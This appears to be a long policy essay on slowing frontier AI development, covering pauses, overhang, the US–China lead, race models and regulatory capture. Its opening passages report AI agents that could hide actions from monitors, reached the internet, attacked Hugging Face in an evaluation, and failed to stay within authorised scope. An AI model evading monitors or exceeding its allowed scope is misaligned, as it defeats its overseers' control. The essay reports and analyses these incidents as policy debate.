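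Outsiders have seen part of this work. METR and the AI safety nonprofit Redwood Research reviewed OpenAI's internal systems earlier in 2026 and found several weaknesses, including one that could have let agents hide hundreds of actions from the monitors. OpenAI told them it had fixed every weakness that affected its production safeguards, but in October the reviewers said they had not verified the fixes. In a statement quoted by The Tribune, OpenAI said its own tests had found no easy way for agents to get online without its monitors noticing, which leaves open the possibility of a difficult way.

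The evidence on GPT-6.1 Astra is thinner. In September Reuters, citing *The Wall Street Journal*, reported that OpenAI had shelved the release because the model did not reliably stay within its authorised scope in internal tests. OpenAI released the next version a month after Astra's planned date, so customers did not wait long. The evidence on Anthropic's pause of its riskier training environments is also thin and comes mainly from a post the company published at the end of August.

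Anthropic's delay of its next flagship model is the only one of the five that did not follow a recent incident or failed test. Amodei attributes it to a higher safety standard that the company had not yet met. Mathur reports in *Anthropic pushes next AI model to January* that dozens of technical staff had already moved to alignment, security and monitoring, and that more than 100 others were following. Anthropic also set up restricted computing clusters to protect the model's weights from theft, and fixed more than 18,000 security issues in its internal systems. It now checks whether each important new algorithm is safe and easy to monitor before using it in training.

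According to UA.News, Amodei says he will extend the delay if he isn't satisfied by January. *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026) adds that outside evaluators have begun working inside the company. They are well placed to confirm that pre-training has stopped and that the staff have moved, but the public evidence for both is still Amodei's own account.

If ordinary safety research cuts transition risk by 10% of its current level each year, six weeks of it would lower a 10% risk only to 9.9%. At 30% a year, it would lower the risk to 9.6%. Any larger benefit from the delay would come from over a hundred engineers changing jobs. Anthropic could have moved them without postponing anything, but the delay made the move easier, since some of them would otherwise have been busy with the training run. The effect of the 18,000 repairs is harder to judge. They may have made theft much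 harder, or they may have left one flaw that is enough for a determined thief.

### Delaying training or delaying release

Outlook India's *Anthropic CEO Calls For AI Industry To Slow Down, Proposes Three-Step Plan* reports that Musk said in response to Amodei's first essay that research was unlikely to slow but that companies could withhold what they develop. A delayed release protects people from customers who would misuse the model, such as a criminal planning a cyberattack. It also gives the company time to study the system after it is finished, which is when Bostrom thinks safety research is most productive.

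Postponing a release does not, on its own, protect against a model that escapes from the company's own computers. OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face during an evaluation, and the model that reached the internet in September was a research model, so a later release would not have made either accident less likely. The company can also use an unreleased model to build the next one, which means capabilities may keep rising while the public sees no change.

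Delaying training prevents these dangers for as long as the model doesn't exist, but it also prevents anyone from studying the model. Anthropic's delay of pre-training comes at an early stage, when a pause is least useful by Bostrom's reasoning. The delay makes more sense if the danger begins during training, because the company then needs secure clusters and working monitors before it starts. A company might also postpone training until it can contain the model, and then postpone release until it understands the model.

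Either kind of delay also postpones benefits. Holding back a finished model deprives hospitals and laboratories of a tool they could use immediately. Delaying training does not affect them right away, but they will get the next model later.

### How a pause can fail

Bostrom lists fourteen ways a pause, or a campaign for one, could backfire. Most involve bad timing, evasion, loss of credibility, permanence or overhang.

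If a pause comes too early, researchers have little to study, and people who conclude that it was pointless may refuse to pause again when it would help. Meanwhile, they remain exposed to dangers that better AI might have reduced. Nobody knows when the last safe moment to pause is, so advocates have to choose whether to risk pausing too early or too late. Pausing a year too early adds a year of needless delay, and the deaths and other losses that result, but the harm from pausing a year too late could be irreversible.

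Evasion is a problem for any rule that outsiders can't check. The Soviet Union signed the 1972 treaty against biological weapons and then employed tens of thousands of people in a secret programme to make them. AI developers might likewise work covertly or move to a country that has not joined a pause, such as China. They might also move into military projects if the pause exempts national security, as the EU AI Act does. Companies could also comply with the wording of a rule without reducing the danger. Large training runs are easier to detect than germ laboratories because they need enormous data centres, and Bostrom suggests inspectors could verify that the biggest ones are idle. Research on better algorithms needs much less equipment and would be harder to find.

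Advocates can lose credibility if they warn of disaster, nobody pauses and no disaster follows. One test of this came in March 2023, when an open letter asked laboratories to stop training models more powerful than GPT-4 for at least six months. The laboratories carried on, and no catastrophe followed. Three years later the heads of Anthropic and OpenAI were calling for a slower pace, so the damage did not last. Bostrom also fears that some campaigners will turn to violence, or that companies will unite against their critics and push their safety researchers aside.

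The opposite failure is a pause that becomes permanent. In 1976 California banned new nuclear power plants until the federal government approved a way to permanently dispose of their waste, and the ban was still in force nearly half a century later. OpenAI's proposal for capability thresholds likewise sets a condition but no end date. Bostrom adds that the people in charge may always be healthy enough to prefer waiting a few more decades. After those decades, a new generation will be in charge and may feel the same.

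Pauses in science have also ended on schedule. Biologists halted some experiments on recombinant DNA in 1974 and resumed them after agreeing on precautions at a conference the next year. In 2014, the US government stopped funding certain experiments that could make viruses more dangerous. It lifted the pause in 2017, after it had written rules for reviewing such experiments. In both cases, somebody had a defined task and the means to finish it.

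Bostrom considers a pause by the leading company the least likely to go wrong in these ways. It needs no new bureaucracy, and it ends by itself when a competitor catches up. But a company with a lead of a few months can pause for only a few months. A government moratorium can last longer, but it is more likely to be evaded or become permanent. An international ban could be even stricter, but it would need an enforcement system that might become oppressive. Short agreements between countries to suspend large training runs for a fixed period, under inspection, avoid some of these dangers.

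### Overhang

Overhang is computing power or methods that build up unused during a pause and allow a sudden jump when it ends. The argument runs as follows:

1. During a pause in training, factories go on making better chips and researchers go on finding better algorithms.
2. More of both produces more capable AI.
3. When the pause ends, companies can use everything that has accumulated at once.
4. Therefore capabilities jump, and people have no experience of the intermediate models to prepare them.

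The size of the jump depends heavily on the length of the pause. Suppose the computing power available for a training run grows fourfold each year. After a six-week delay, a company could use 17% more, which is hardly noticeable. After two years it could use 16 times as much, and after five years about 1,000 times as much. Overhang is therefore a weak objection to slowdowns like those of 2026, but it may be a strong objection to a pause of several years.

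Even a large overhang only returns AI to the level it would have reached without the pause, and the safety research done during the pause remains. But people lose the chance to learn from weaker models along the way, which matters most if safety research depends on studying systems close to the dangerous one.

In 2023 Jeffrey Heninger of AI Impacts looked for overhang in other technologies and found no clear example. Tall buildings show the usual pattern. The Empire State Building, finished in 1931, remained the world's tallest until 1970. Engineering improved during the Depression and the Second World War, but builders then resumed from a lower level instead of jumping to the height that the earlier trend would have predicted.

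Unlike skyscrapers, chips can be stockpiled, and a company can put a large stock of them to work within weeks. AI has had at least one jump of this kind. In 2012 a neural network called AlexNet, trained on two graphics cards designed for video games, achieved an error rate of 15% in a leading image-recognition contest, compared with 26% for the next-best entry. Suitable cards had been on sale for several years before anyone used them so well. The jump came from applying a new method to unused hardware, not from lifting a ban, but it shows that accumulated computing power can lead to a sudden advance.

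The first premise may fail in a long pause. Companies buy advanced chips largely to train and run better models, so they would probably order fewer if they couldn't train any. If growth were twofold a year instead of fourfold, the increase over five years would be 32-fold instead of 1,000-fold. Governments could reduce it further by limiting chips as well as training, and the ban that Yudkowsky and Soares want would cover both computing infrastructure and research on algorithms. The third premise fails if the restart is gradual, with a limit on how much larger each new training run may be.

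Methods are harder to restrict than chips. Anthropic has continued its smaller research projects during its delay, and Amodei acknowledges that they will make up for some of the lost time, according to UA.News. When pre-training starts in January, the company will have better methods than it had in November.

Pacing can produce an overhang too. If available computing power quadruples each year and a rule lets companies only double their use, then after five years a company that broke the rule could train with 32 times the permitted amount. A long slowdown therefore needs limits on the supply of chips, or inspectors who can see how companies use them.

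## Checking whether a rival would overtake

American companies can slow down without Chinese companies doing the same, so many people in Washington conclude that a slowdown would give China the lead. That depends on how large the American lead is and how much a slowdown would shrink it. How much losing the lead would matter depends on what the leader gains and whether China is trying to win the same thing.

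### How far behind Chinese models are

Most measurements put the best Chinese models six to seven months behind the best American ones. The research group Epoch finds an average lag of about seven months, according to the newsletter ChinaTalk. 80,000 Hours' *China's AI runs on American chips* gives six and a half months, meaning that Chinese models now do about as well on tests as American models did that long ago. ChinaTalk adds about two months to the American lead because Epoch dates models by public release. American companies often use their best models internally for months first, while Chinese companies tend to release theirs quickly.

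Others think the lead is much smaller. The Cipher Brief's *America's AI Strategy Is Fighting the Last War* and Asia Society's *Misdiagnosing the U.S.–China AI Race* both say it has shrunk from a year or more to two or three months. Part of the disagreement may come from the choice of test. Noahpinion's *America is still beating China in the AI race* reports that the Chinese company Z.ai, also known as Zhipu, claimed a slightly higher score than Anthropic's Mythos 5 on one test of finding security flaws. Nobody had independently verified the result, which covered only that skill.

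The gap may be growing again. On 19 November 2026 a US rule took effect that requires many overseas data centres to get a licence before renting large amounts of advanced computing power to Chinese companies. The Institute for Progress estimates that rented computing power makes up nearly a quarter of China's supply and smuggled chips another fifth, according to Mint's *America’s new chip controls will hit China’s AI industry hard*. Lin's *US Curbs On Overseas Computing Could Delay Flagship Chinese SI Models* reports that Zhipu had planned to release its next flagship model in November, but one source expected the rule to delay it until early 2027 or later. Tom's Hardware's *Beijing’s AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind* suggests the gap could reach nine months.

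Large Chinese companies can reduce the effect of US chip restrictions more than smaller ones can. Alibaba is training its next models on its own chips, according to The Korea Times' *US chip restrictions cast shadow over Chinese AI labs* (2026), and Mint reports that several large companies have stockpiled Nvidia chips.

### How much China gains by following

ChinaTalk compares Chinese companies to a cyclist who meets less wind by riding close behind the leader. The companies train on the outputs of American models, buy training data more cheaply a few months after American companies do, and copy methods that already work. ChinaTalk estimates that without this help, China would be 13 to 14 months behind.

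The estimate builds on work by the Institute for Progress. The top American companies have about 16 times as much computing power as the top Chinese ones, and past trends suggest that such an advantage should produce a lead of about 13 months. Distillation seems to cut that lead by about half. The evidence for distillation's effect is scarce, and much of it comes from experiments by the Chinese company DeepSeek.

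The first step is also sensitive to the ratio of computing power. Sixteen is four doublings, so each doubling adds a little over three months of lead. RAND's *China's AI Models Are Closing the Gap* (2025) gave the United States 77% of computing capacity and China 12%, only about a six-to-one ratio. Another estimate gives a leading American company 3.5 times the computing power of its Chinese counterpart. At that ratio, the difference in computing power alone would account for a lead of about six months, nearly the whole gap that Epoch observes, so following would explain almost none of China's progress.

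American companies have begun to make it harder for rivals to keep up by training on their models' output, a practice called distillation. Anthropic says early evidence suggests that its new protections cut the data distillers collect by 90% to 99%, though it expects distillers to find ways around the protections. Anyone who uses an American model for programming can still see the code it writes and the steps it takes, and a Chinese company can train on both.

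### What a slowdown would cost

If Chinese companies kept up their full speed, every extra month that Americans took for safety work would shorten the American lead by a month, so a seven-month lead would allow seven extra months. Amodei's plan is to gain a year or two. ChinaTalk estimates that the lead would be 13 to 14 months if China could not follow. That would be enough for one year but not two, unless China also slowed down or export controls widened the lead in the meantime.

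ChinaTalk examines two kinds of slowdown. In one, the United States limits research inputs by capping companies' computing power or restricting their use of AI to automate research. ChinaTalk expects this to erase much of the American lead but probably not all of it, because each step in capability needs several times more computing power than the last. On the scaling above, American companies that gave up half their computing power would lose about three months. Restricting automated research might set them back further. If AI accounts for most of the twofold speed-up that METR found at Anthropic, a company that gave up all AI help with research could lose nearly six months of progress in a year.

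In ChinaTalk's other scenario, American companies keep building at full speed but wait longer to release each model. If they held models back for an extra six months, Chinese companies would start learning from each one six months later, and the true gap might stay the same or even widen. But the gap visible to the public would shrink at first. Epoch's measure would drop from seven months to about one before the lack of new American models slowed Chinese companies, and politicians might well take this as proof that China was catching up.

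This scenario also depends on keeping the unreleased models secret. A spy who copied a model's weights would let China catch up at once.

### A nine-to-one advantage in computing power

In *Can the US Afford to Pace the Frontier?*, an essay from the research organisation Forethought, Parrack (2026) argues that a lead of a few months in research matters less than America's nine-to-one advantage in total AI computing power, which China would need years to match. He considers measures such as capping the computing power that companies use for research while letting them continue to deploy AI.

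He first converts computing power into research speed. More chips allow more experiments at once and more AI researchers, but many experiments have to wait for the results of earlier ones. He therefore estimates that having 3.5 times the computing power of a Chinese company makes research only about 1.9 times as fast, roughly the square root. An American company that fell back to China's level could still match its rival's research speed with a fraction of its own chips. Or it could use twice as many chips as its rival for research, and the rest for safety and security.

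The second part of the argument concerns deployment. If the United States has nine units of computing power and China has one, and China devotes half of its unit to research, the United States can match that and have 8.5 units left, 17 times as much as China. Even with equally good models, the United States could run far more AI workers in its economy and armed forces.

Parrack considers three objections: that China might pool its chips while American companies can't, that export controls might fail, and that the United States might lose its lead by accident. On his own figures, the first is serious. If an American company had 3.5 times as many chips as each of four Chinese companies, the four together would still have slightly more. ChinaTalk's *No Jensen, Not All Compute is Created Equal* says Chinese companies would be unlikely to combine easily because they compete fiercely with one another,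 but a government that believed it was losing a decisive race might force them to.

If export controls failed, America's nine-to-one advantage in chips would shrink, and changing the speed of research would not restore it. If America lost its lead by accident, its large stock of chips would help it catch up with a rival that was slightly ahead. The chips would help less if the rival's models were much better, because many copies of a weaker model may not be able to stop a cyberattack by a stronger one.

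Like Rao, Parrack argues that pacing could slow companies only slightly, because a steadier pace might have prevented some of OpenAI's interruptions in 2026. Pacing would also give companies time to protect their models from theft.

### What the leader would gain

People who want to race usually expect the winner to gain what Bostrom calls a decisive strategic advantage, which is enough superiority to dominate the world. In *Against racing to AGI*, Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum (2025) doubt that coming first would give the winner that advantage.

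They suggest that an AI at level 30 might let its owner dominate a country whose AI was at level 15, but not one whose AI was at level 29. Military strength also depends on large numbers of weapons, which take time to manufacture. A rival could steal the leading model or sabotage the data centre that runs it. The Cipher Brief likewise says that no single threshold gives a decisive advantage, and Lawfare points out that the space race had a clear finish in the Moon landing, while the AI race has none.

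The best reply is that a lead of a few months could come to matter much more. If the length of tasks that AI can complete doubles every four months, an AI seven months ahead can complete tasks about three times as long. If self-improving AI cut the doubling time to one month, the same lead would mean tasks 128 times as long. But such rapid progress would also make it harder for anyone to keep control of the AI, and a government that lost control of its AI could not use its lead.

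A rival that expected the other side to gain a decisive advantage might also attack first. Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung (2026), in *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race*, think that policymakers would probably dismiss superintelligence as science fiction and that nuclear weapons would deter both sides. But they note that the United States risked nuclear war over Soviet missiles in Cuba, and that many of the world's advanced chips come from Taiwan, which China claims.

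A lead can be valuable without being decisive. Noahpinion describes a case in which China's AI could break into American banks and erase people's savings. The United States would be very unlikely to respond with nuclear weapons, and it couldn't hack back if better Chinese models were defending Chinese systems. Noahpinion also argues that China would be more willing to cooperate on safety with a country that was comfortably ahead, and Anthropic makes the same claim in its scenarios for 2028. The former OpenAI researcher Leopold Aschenbrenner argued in 2024 that a healthy lead could be "cashed in" later, when safety work needed more time.

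This is a strong case for having a lead. Export controls and better security can preserve a lead without faster research, so the case is compatible with pacing. Aschenbrenner's version depends on eventually slowing down. Rendall and colleagues doubt that the American government would use a lead this way, since the Trump administration has shown little concern about alignment. They add that an American monopoly on superintelligence could also make a dictatorship possible in the United States.

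### How large a lead would be enough

Zilan Qian, a researcher at the institute GovAI, asked people in Washington how large a lead the United States needed before it could slow down. Nobody gave her a clear answer. She infers from American policies that the unspoken answer is "the larger, the better", and argues that no measured lead will feel large enough to people who are anxious about losing.

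Whenever tests show that China is behind, she observes, people bring up some other Chinese advantage. She thinks several of them have little bearing on a slowdown:

- **Talent.** Of 100 researchers of Chinese origin who worked at American institutions in 2019, 87 were still at American institutions in 2025. Leading Chinese companies have far fewer staff than American ones and pay about an eighth as much.
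- **Electricity.** China generates about twice as much as the United States, but industry uses almost two-thirds of it, and extra power doesn't make up for missing chips.
- **Data.** Only about 1.1% of web content is in Chinese, so Chinese and American companies train on much the same material. Progress also depends increasingly on specialised training data, and the Chinese companies that produce it are at an early stage.

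Some of this is open to dispute. 80,000 Hours reports that more and more of China's top researchers are staying in China, a trend Qian's figure doesn't capture because it covers only people who had already left. Her main point doesn't depend on these details. Anyone who says the United States must get further ahead before it slows down should be able to say how large a lead would be enough. Without a number, the condition can never be met, so the argument becomes one for never slowing down.

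### What models of a race predict

Stuart Armstrong, Nick Bostrom and Carl Shulman analysed a simple race in *Racing to the Precipice* (2016). Each team has a skill level and chooses a level of caution between 0 and 1. Caution slows a team down, so the winner is the team with the highest skill minus caution. The winner's level of caution is also the probability that its AI causes no disaster.

Suppose every team knows how skilled the others are. If the leader is too careful, the team in second place can win by being more reckless. The leader's caution can therefore be no higher than

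s = Δ/e

where Δ is its lead in skill and e is enmity, which measures how much worse a team considers a rival's safe victory than its own, from 0 to 1. With a lead of 0.3 and complete enmity, s is 0.3 and the chance of disaster is 70%. If enmity falls to 0.5, s rises to 0.6 and the chance of disaster falls to 40%. The model thus gives some support to people who want a larger lead, but a less hostile relationship does the same work.

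Additional competitors can raise the risk because they narrow the gap between the leading teams. If skill is spread evenly at random, the average gap between the top two teams is a third of the full range when there are two teams and a sixth when there are five. More information about who is ahead can also raise the risk. A team that knows it is just behind can win by being slightly more reckless, while a team that has no idea who is ahead gains little from this because it probably won't change who wins. This suggests a drawback to publishing every change in the lead, but it doesn't show that inspections are harmful, since the model has no agreements to inspect.

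The length of the race also matters. *To Regulate or Not* (The Anh Han and colleagues, 2020) models teams that repeatedly choose between safe and unsafe work and tend to copy whoever does best. Unsafe teams move faster but risk setbacks and getting caught. If a team can win soon, those that ignore safety tend to come out ahead, and under some conditions everyone would be better off with rules to stop them. In a long race, society sometimes gains from more risk-taking, and in those cases strict safety rules would do harm. Forecasts for AGI run from 2027 to the 2040s, so nobody can be sure which kind of race this is.

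Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum use an even simpler game between two countries, in which only the ranking of the payoffs matters. They start with the payoffs that supporters of racing seem to assume. They then lower the payoff when both countries race, because of the added danger, and after that the payoff for racing alone, because the prize is doubtful.

| | Supporters' assumptions | After counting the danger | After doubting the prize |
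|---|---|---|---|
| Neither races | 3 each | 3 each | 3 each |
| Only one races | 4 for the racer, 0 for the other | 4 for the racer, 0 for the other | 3 for the racer, 0 for the other |
| Both race | 2 each | 1 each | 1 each |

With the supporters' payoffs, each country does better by racing, whatever the other does. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum say this is no longer true in the last column, but their numbers support only a weak version of that claim. A country gets 3 either way if its rival holds back, but if its rival races, it gets 1 by racing and 0 by holding back. Racing is never worse, so a nervous government would still race. When the rival holds back, holding back too is better only if cooperation brings some further benefit, as they expect, or if racing alone is worse than they assume. Even then, each country needs good reason to believe that the other is holding back, which is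 why Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum want agreements with verification and penalties.

Katja Grace of AI Impacts argued in *Time* in 2023 that going fast may not benefit even a selfish AI developer. She compared developers to people on thin ice with treasure on the far shore. Anyone who runs may reach the treasure first, but may also break the ice under everyone, including themselves.

The selfish case for racing depends heavily on the belief that the loser loses everything. Suppose racing raises a country's chance of winning from 40% to 60%, but also raises the chance of a catastrophe that leaves everyone with nothing from 10% to 25%. If winning is worth 100 and coming second is worth 50, holding back is worth 0.9 × (0.4 × 100 + 0.6 × 50) = 63 and racing is worth 0.75 × (0.6 × 100 + 0.4 × 50) = 60, so even a selfish country should hold back. If coming second is worth nothing, holding back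 is worth 36 and racing is worth 45, so a selfish country should race.

### Whether China wants the same prize

Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, a Cambridge researcher, looked for signs that China is racing to build AGI and use it for lasting dominance. He found none in public rhetoric or in public evidence about investment and the concentration of resources. Rendall and colleagues quote his conclusion that US-linked people and organisations "almost entirely constructed and promoted" the story of such a race. They add that neither country has imposed the secrecy that surrounded early nuclear weapons. Chinese companies even publish many of their best models for anyone to download.

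Other accounts of Chinese policy fit his. Brookings' *Are the US and China really in an AI “race”?* (2026) says the Chinese government wants its own chip supply and lower costs, and that China leads in robots and other physical uses of AI. According to Astral Codex Ten's *Why AI Safety Won't Make America Lose The Race With China*, China plans to stay a year or two behind the best models and gain its advantage by applying AI in factories and weapons. A government that expected superintelligence to decide everything would be unlikely to accept that delay.

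Some evidence also counts against Ó hÉigeartaigh's view. Transformer's *How Silicon Valley sold Washington an AI race* notes that in 2017 China's government set a goal of becoming a world leader in AI by 2030. The researcher Sihao Huang told 80,000 Hours that the government is very much motivated by the idea of winning the technology race. In September 2025 Eddie Wu, the chief executive of Alibaba, described superintelligence as the ultimate goal of AI development. Public evidence would also reveal little about a secret programme.

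Wanting to lead in technology is different from wanting to dominate the world with superintelligence, and companies don't necessarily share their government's ambitions. The evidence up to 2026 suggests that some Chinese companies want superintelligence, while their government wants strong AI industries but has not organised the country around a single project. That could change quickly if Chinese leaders came to believe that the United States was about to gain a decisive advantage. In the meantime, if China mostly follows the United States, faster progress by American companies towards dangerous levels of AI would bring China there sooner too.

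### The German bomb and the missile gap

Fear of a rival has led people to set false deadlines before. Otto Hahn and Fritz Strassmann discovered nuclear fission in Berlin in December 1938, and physicists who had fled Hitler feared that Germany would build an atomic bomb first. Albert Einstein warned President Roosevelt in August 1939. By 1942, when the American bomb project began in earnest, German army officials had concluded that a bomb would come too late to affect the war. German physicists kept working towards a reactor but never got one to sustain a chain reaction. In November 1944, Allied investigators found a German physicist's papers in Strasbourg and learned from them how little Germany had achieved.

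The mistake was hard to see because Germany had the physicist Werner Heisenberg, Czech uranium mines and a Norwegian plant that made heavy water for reactors, which seemed to be what it needed to build a bomb. Its secrecy would have looked the same whether or not it was building one. Allied physicists had worked out that a bomb was feasible and assumed that their German colleagues had too. Their fear was reasonable given what they knew in 1939. But the project continued after its original reason had gone. The physicist Joseph Rotblat left once he learned that Germany had no bomb programme, but almost everyone else stayed, and the United States used the bombs on Japan after Germany had surrendered.

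The missile gap was an easier mistake to discover. After the Soviet Union launched the Sputnik satellite in 1957, American intelligence analysts thought the Soviets might have hundreds of intercontinental missiles by the early 1960s. John F. Kennedy campaigned in 1960 on the claim that the United States was falling behind. In September 1961, with the help of satellite photographs, the analysts cut their estimate to between 10 and 25 launchers. The true number was probably about four, and the United States was well ahead.

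Until then American spy planes had photographed only part of the Soviet Union, so they might have found no missile bases because they had looked in the wrong places. The Soviet leader Nikita Khrushchev encouraged the error by boasting that his factories turned out missiles like sausages. Analysts also estimated how many missiles the Soviet Union could build, which was far more than it chose to build. The United States still deployed 1,000 Minuteman missiles. The Soviet Union then built so many of its own that by about 1970 it had more intercontinental missiles than the United States.

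Checking on Chinese AI is easier than counting Soviet missiles was, because anyone can test the models that Chinese companies release. China's intentions are harder to check, as Germany's were. What a country could do with its engineers and electricity is again a poor guide to what it has decided to do.

Governments have also underestimated their rivals. In September 1949 the Central Intelligence Agency judged that the Soviet Union would most probably have an atomic bomb in mid-1953. Three weeks earlier, the Soviet Union had already tested one, with the help of a design that the physicist Klaus Fuchs had passed on from inside the American project.

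## Who gains from urgency, and what the word "race" does

The claim that the US trailed the Soviet Union in missiles suited Khrushchev, Kennedy and the US Air Force, which wanted more missiles. The claim was false, but anyone who dismissed it because of those motives would have been right only by luck. An Air Force officer who warned in 1949 that the Soviets were close to an atomic bomb would have had a similar motive and been correct.

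If someone stands to gain from a claim, that is a reason to check it, but it doesn't show that the claim is false. Suppose someone thinks there is a 10% chance that a new model is dangerous, and the developer then warns that it is. If the developer would give this warning 90% of the time when the model was dangerous and 10% of the time when it wasn't, the chance rises to 50%. If the developer profits from alarm, and would still warn 90% of the time when the model was dangerous but 60% of the time when it wasn't, the chance rises only to 14%. If the motive is so strong that the developer would warn 90% of the time either way, the warning is worthless as evidence, and the chance stays at 10% rather than falling.

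### Interests in going faster

Rules slow developers down and cost them money, and a foreign rival gives them a convenient reason to ask for fewer. *Mutually Assured Deregulation* (Abiri, 2025) quotes OpenAI's March 2025 warning to the White House of a Chinese Communist Party "determined to overtake us by 2030". OpenAI also proposed that any federal requirements for AI companies be voluntary, according to *The Storm Clouds Looming Past the State Moratorium* (Brennan, Kak and Myers West, 2025). In June 2025 the US Chamber of Commerce, writing on behalf of hundreds of businesses, supported a ten-year moratorium on state AI regulation. Supporters said the United States would lose the race to China without it, but Congress did not enact it.

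Chip makers have a similar interest. NDTV reports that on one day after the Democrats' midterm victory, Nvidia's shares fell by 9.3% and AMD's by 17.3% because investors feared closer scrutiny of data centres and slower AI development. The S&P 500 also fell by 4.4%, so not all of the loss was specific to chip makers. Talk of a race can help them by removing rules on data centres, but it also hurts them by justifying the export controls that Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, has repeatedly criticised.

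### Interests in going slower

In September 2026 Trump asked when an industry's leaders had ever sought regulation that would bankrupt them. The New Indian Express responds by citing the economist George Stigler, who argued in 1971 that industries generally acquire regulation for their own benefit. Economists call this regulatory capture. Townhall's *Against AI Regulatory Capture* (2026) gives the example of the Civil Aeronautics Board, which regulated American airlines for 40 years without approving a new trunk carrier (major airline).

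David Sacks, a venture capitalist who used to advise Trump on AI, has accused Anthropic of seeking regulatory capture since 2025. According to Freedom Bunker's *The Man Who Saw Through Anthropic Before The Rest Of The World* (2026), he accepted that job losses and loss of control were legitimate worries but said there was no evidence for the level of alarm. In August 2026 he answered one race-against-time argument with another, comparing testing before release to queueing at the Department of Motor Vehicles and saying, "China's gonna win if we do this." In September he described Amodei's plan for companies to slow down together as a cartel.

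Simple arithmetic supports part of this charge. An audit that costs $5 million a year takes 0.01% of the revenue of a company that earns $50 billion, but half the revenue of a start-up that earns $10 million. A uniform requirement would therefore favour large companies. Amodei replied in August that his proposals restrain the leaders and help smaller competitors, according to 吕 (2026) in *冲刺IPO前夕，Anthropic CEO首次公开回应监管质疑*. He cited California's SB 53, which he said excludes companies with revenue below $500 million, and he called the choice between regulation and dispersed power a false dilemma. An exemption protects small companies, but it does less for a challenger that has just grown past the limit.

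How a law treats open models, which anyone can download, matters more. They trail the best closed models by about four months. If the law slowed only the leading companies, open models would catch up sooner, which would hurt Anthropic. If it also held back open models as they approached the frontier, it could preserve Anthropic's lead. Amodei supports testing them at that point. There is a safety case for this, since a dangerous model is dangerous whoever releases it, but it is also the part of his policy that most closely matches his company's interest.

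Brennan and colleagues fear a different kind of capture, in which companies ask for a weak federal law that overrides stronger state laws. They point to Washington state's facial recognition law, which Microsoft supported and which provided for optional audits when many campaigners wanted to ban police use. In autumn 2026, a draft federal bill that Anthropic had shared with a few congressional offices leaked. Anthony Cimino, Anthropic's head of federal affairs, replied that any override of state law should be narrow and promised to revise the text. In *Anthropic Does Not Understand Why Its Draft Bill Was Unacceptable and Troubling*, thezvi objected that the draft fell short of the "very strong federal standard" that Anthropic had named as the condition for an override.

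Amodei's November essay opposes a broad override and supports keeping companies liable for harm, which answers Townhall's complaint that his first essay did not mention product liability. UA.News reports that the economist Alex Tabarrok doubts the charge of regulatory capture because he thinks capture usually happens slowly and in private, whereas people are debating AI rules in public. The leaked bill shows that some of the work was private, though critics soon won a promise of changes once the bill was public.

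Critics also question the evaluators' independence. The American Conservative's *Dario Amodei’s AI Cartel* reports that METR gets part of its funding from Open Philanthropy, whose co-founder Holden Karnofsky works at Anthropic and is married to its president, Daniela Amodei. Anthropic has also hired the consulting firm Accenture as an evaluator, for $1 billion over five years. These ties matter because most of the public evidence that AI is speeding up Anthropic's research comes from METR. However, METR has published findings that are awkward for Anthropic, including METR's view that the July models may already have crossed an early-warning threshold. There would be much less reason to doubt the evaluators if a public agency chose and paid them.

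Some attempts to expose a person's motive give no evidence about whether their claim is true. For example, the researcher Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic in September and accused the industry of "gambling with our lives". Townhall pointed out that he had worked there for no more than four months, had once held a scholarship from an Anthropic investor's foundation, and had posted 18 minutes after *The Wall Street Journal* published its story.

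### Anthropic's stock-market listing

Anthropic's shares began trading on the Nasdaq on 19 November 2026, after an offering that raised $81.3 billion, the largest in history. Eleven days later, Amodei announced a delay in training the next model. The Tech Trenches blog post *Same Song, New Ticker* points out that the prospectus, filed on 26 October, had already disclosed a delay of "more than a month" and listed it as a risk. After the listing, Amodei presented the delay as an example of safety leadership. The shares rose by about 7% on the morning of the news, but index funds had to buy the stock that day, so the rise doesn't show that the essay impressed investors.

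The prospectus is also evidence that the delay was real and potentially costly, because a company that misleads investors in a prospectus risks being sued. Yeni Şafak's *Anthropic IPO faces commoditization risks* quotes the prospectus's warning that safety measures "could slow our capability gains relative to competitors", and reports that models less than six months old brought in over 80% of the previous quarter's revenue. Such heavy dependence on new models gives the company a strong reason not to delay them.

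Other evidence supports the critics. Reuters reported, according to Inc. Russia, that Anthropic was considering a new release to counter GPT-6 Astra while Amodei was calling for a slowdown. Anthropic's advisers and existing investors insisted that slower releases would not hurt the company much. Anthropic released two models ten days before the listing. Amodei replies that Anthropic has often given up revenue or part of its lead for safety, and says it held back its Mythos model from February to June, but this is his own account. The timing of the listing fits both sincere concern and good marketing. Better tests are whether the embedded evaluators confirm the delay, and whether Anthropic supports rules that would burden it more than its rivals.

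China's government has an interest too. It called the slowdown appeals "fearmongering" from a "Cold War playbook", according to TechRadar's *Why are US AI giants calling for ‘Pacing The Frontier’*. Amodei had written that a Chinese lead in AI would be a grave danger to the world, and had proposed tighter chip controls alongside a slowdown. China wants those controls to end. Its complaint suggests that the last step of his plan, cooperation with authoritarian governments, will be harder while the plan also aims to keep China behind. The complaint has no bearing on whether AI agents can escape their developers' control.

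### What the word "race" does

*An AI Race for Strategic Advantage* (2018), by Stephen Cave and Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, distinguishes the dangers of talking about a race, of actually racing, and of somebody winning. Talk can do harm even if nobody is racing, because it makes cooperation look naive and may persuade a rival to start racing. In the race model by Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, greater enmity raises the chance of disaster even if nobody's technology changes. A 2019 Carnegie Endowment commentary argues that sharing data and software becomes much harder once the United States sees AI as an arms race.

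Securitisation theory, set out by Barry Buzan, Ole Wæver and Jaap de Wilde in their 1998 book *Security*, describes how such language gains political force. A speaker declares that something threatens the survival of a nation or another thing people value. If the audience accepts this, a government can take measures that ordinary politics would not allow. The theory applies whether or not the threat is real, and it applies equally to both sides of the AI debate. Bessent's remark that nothing else would matter if China took the lead could justify setting aside safety rules. Sanders's call to treat AI as a national emergency could justify a permanent ban. Either case raises the questions of what the emergency would permit, who would hold the new powers, and when they would end.

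Abiri studies how governments and companies use the arms-race idea against regulation. He calls the result the "Regulation Sacrifice" and argues that it depends on three assumptions:

- **A durable lead.** Abiri answers that the performance gap between American and Chinese models shrank from 9% to 2% in 13 months.
- **Faster innovation without rules.** He answers that clear rules often reduce uncertainty and attract investment.
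- **A net gain in security.** He answers that deregulation makes cyberattacks, biological weapons and uncontrollable AI more likely.

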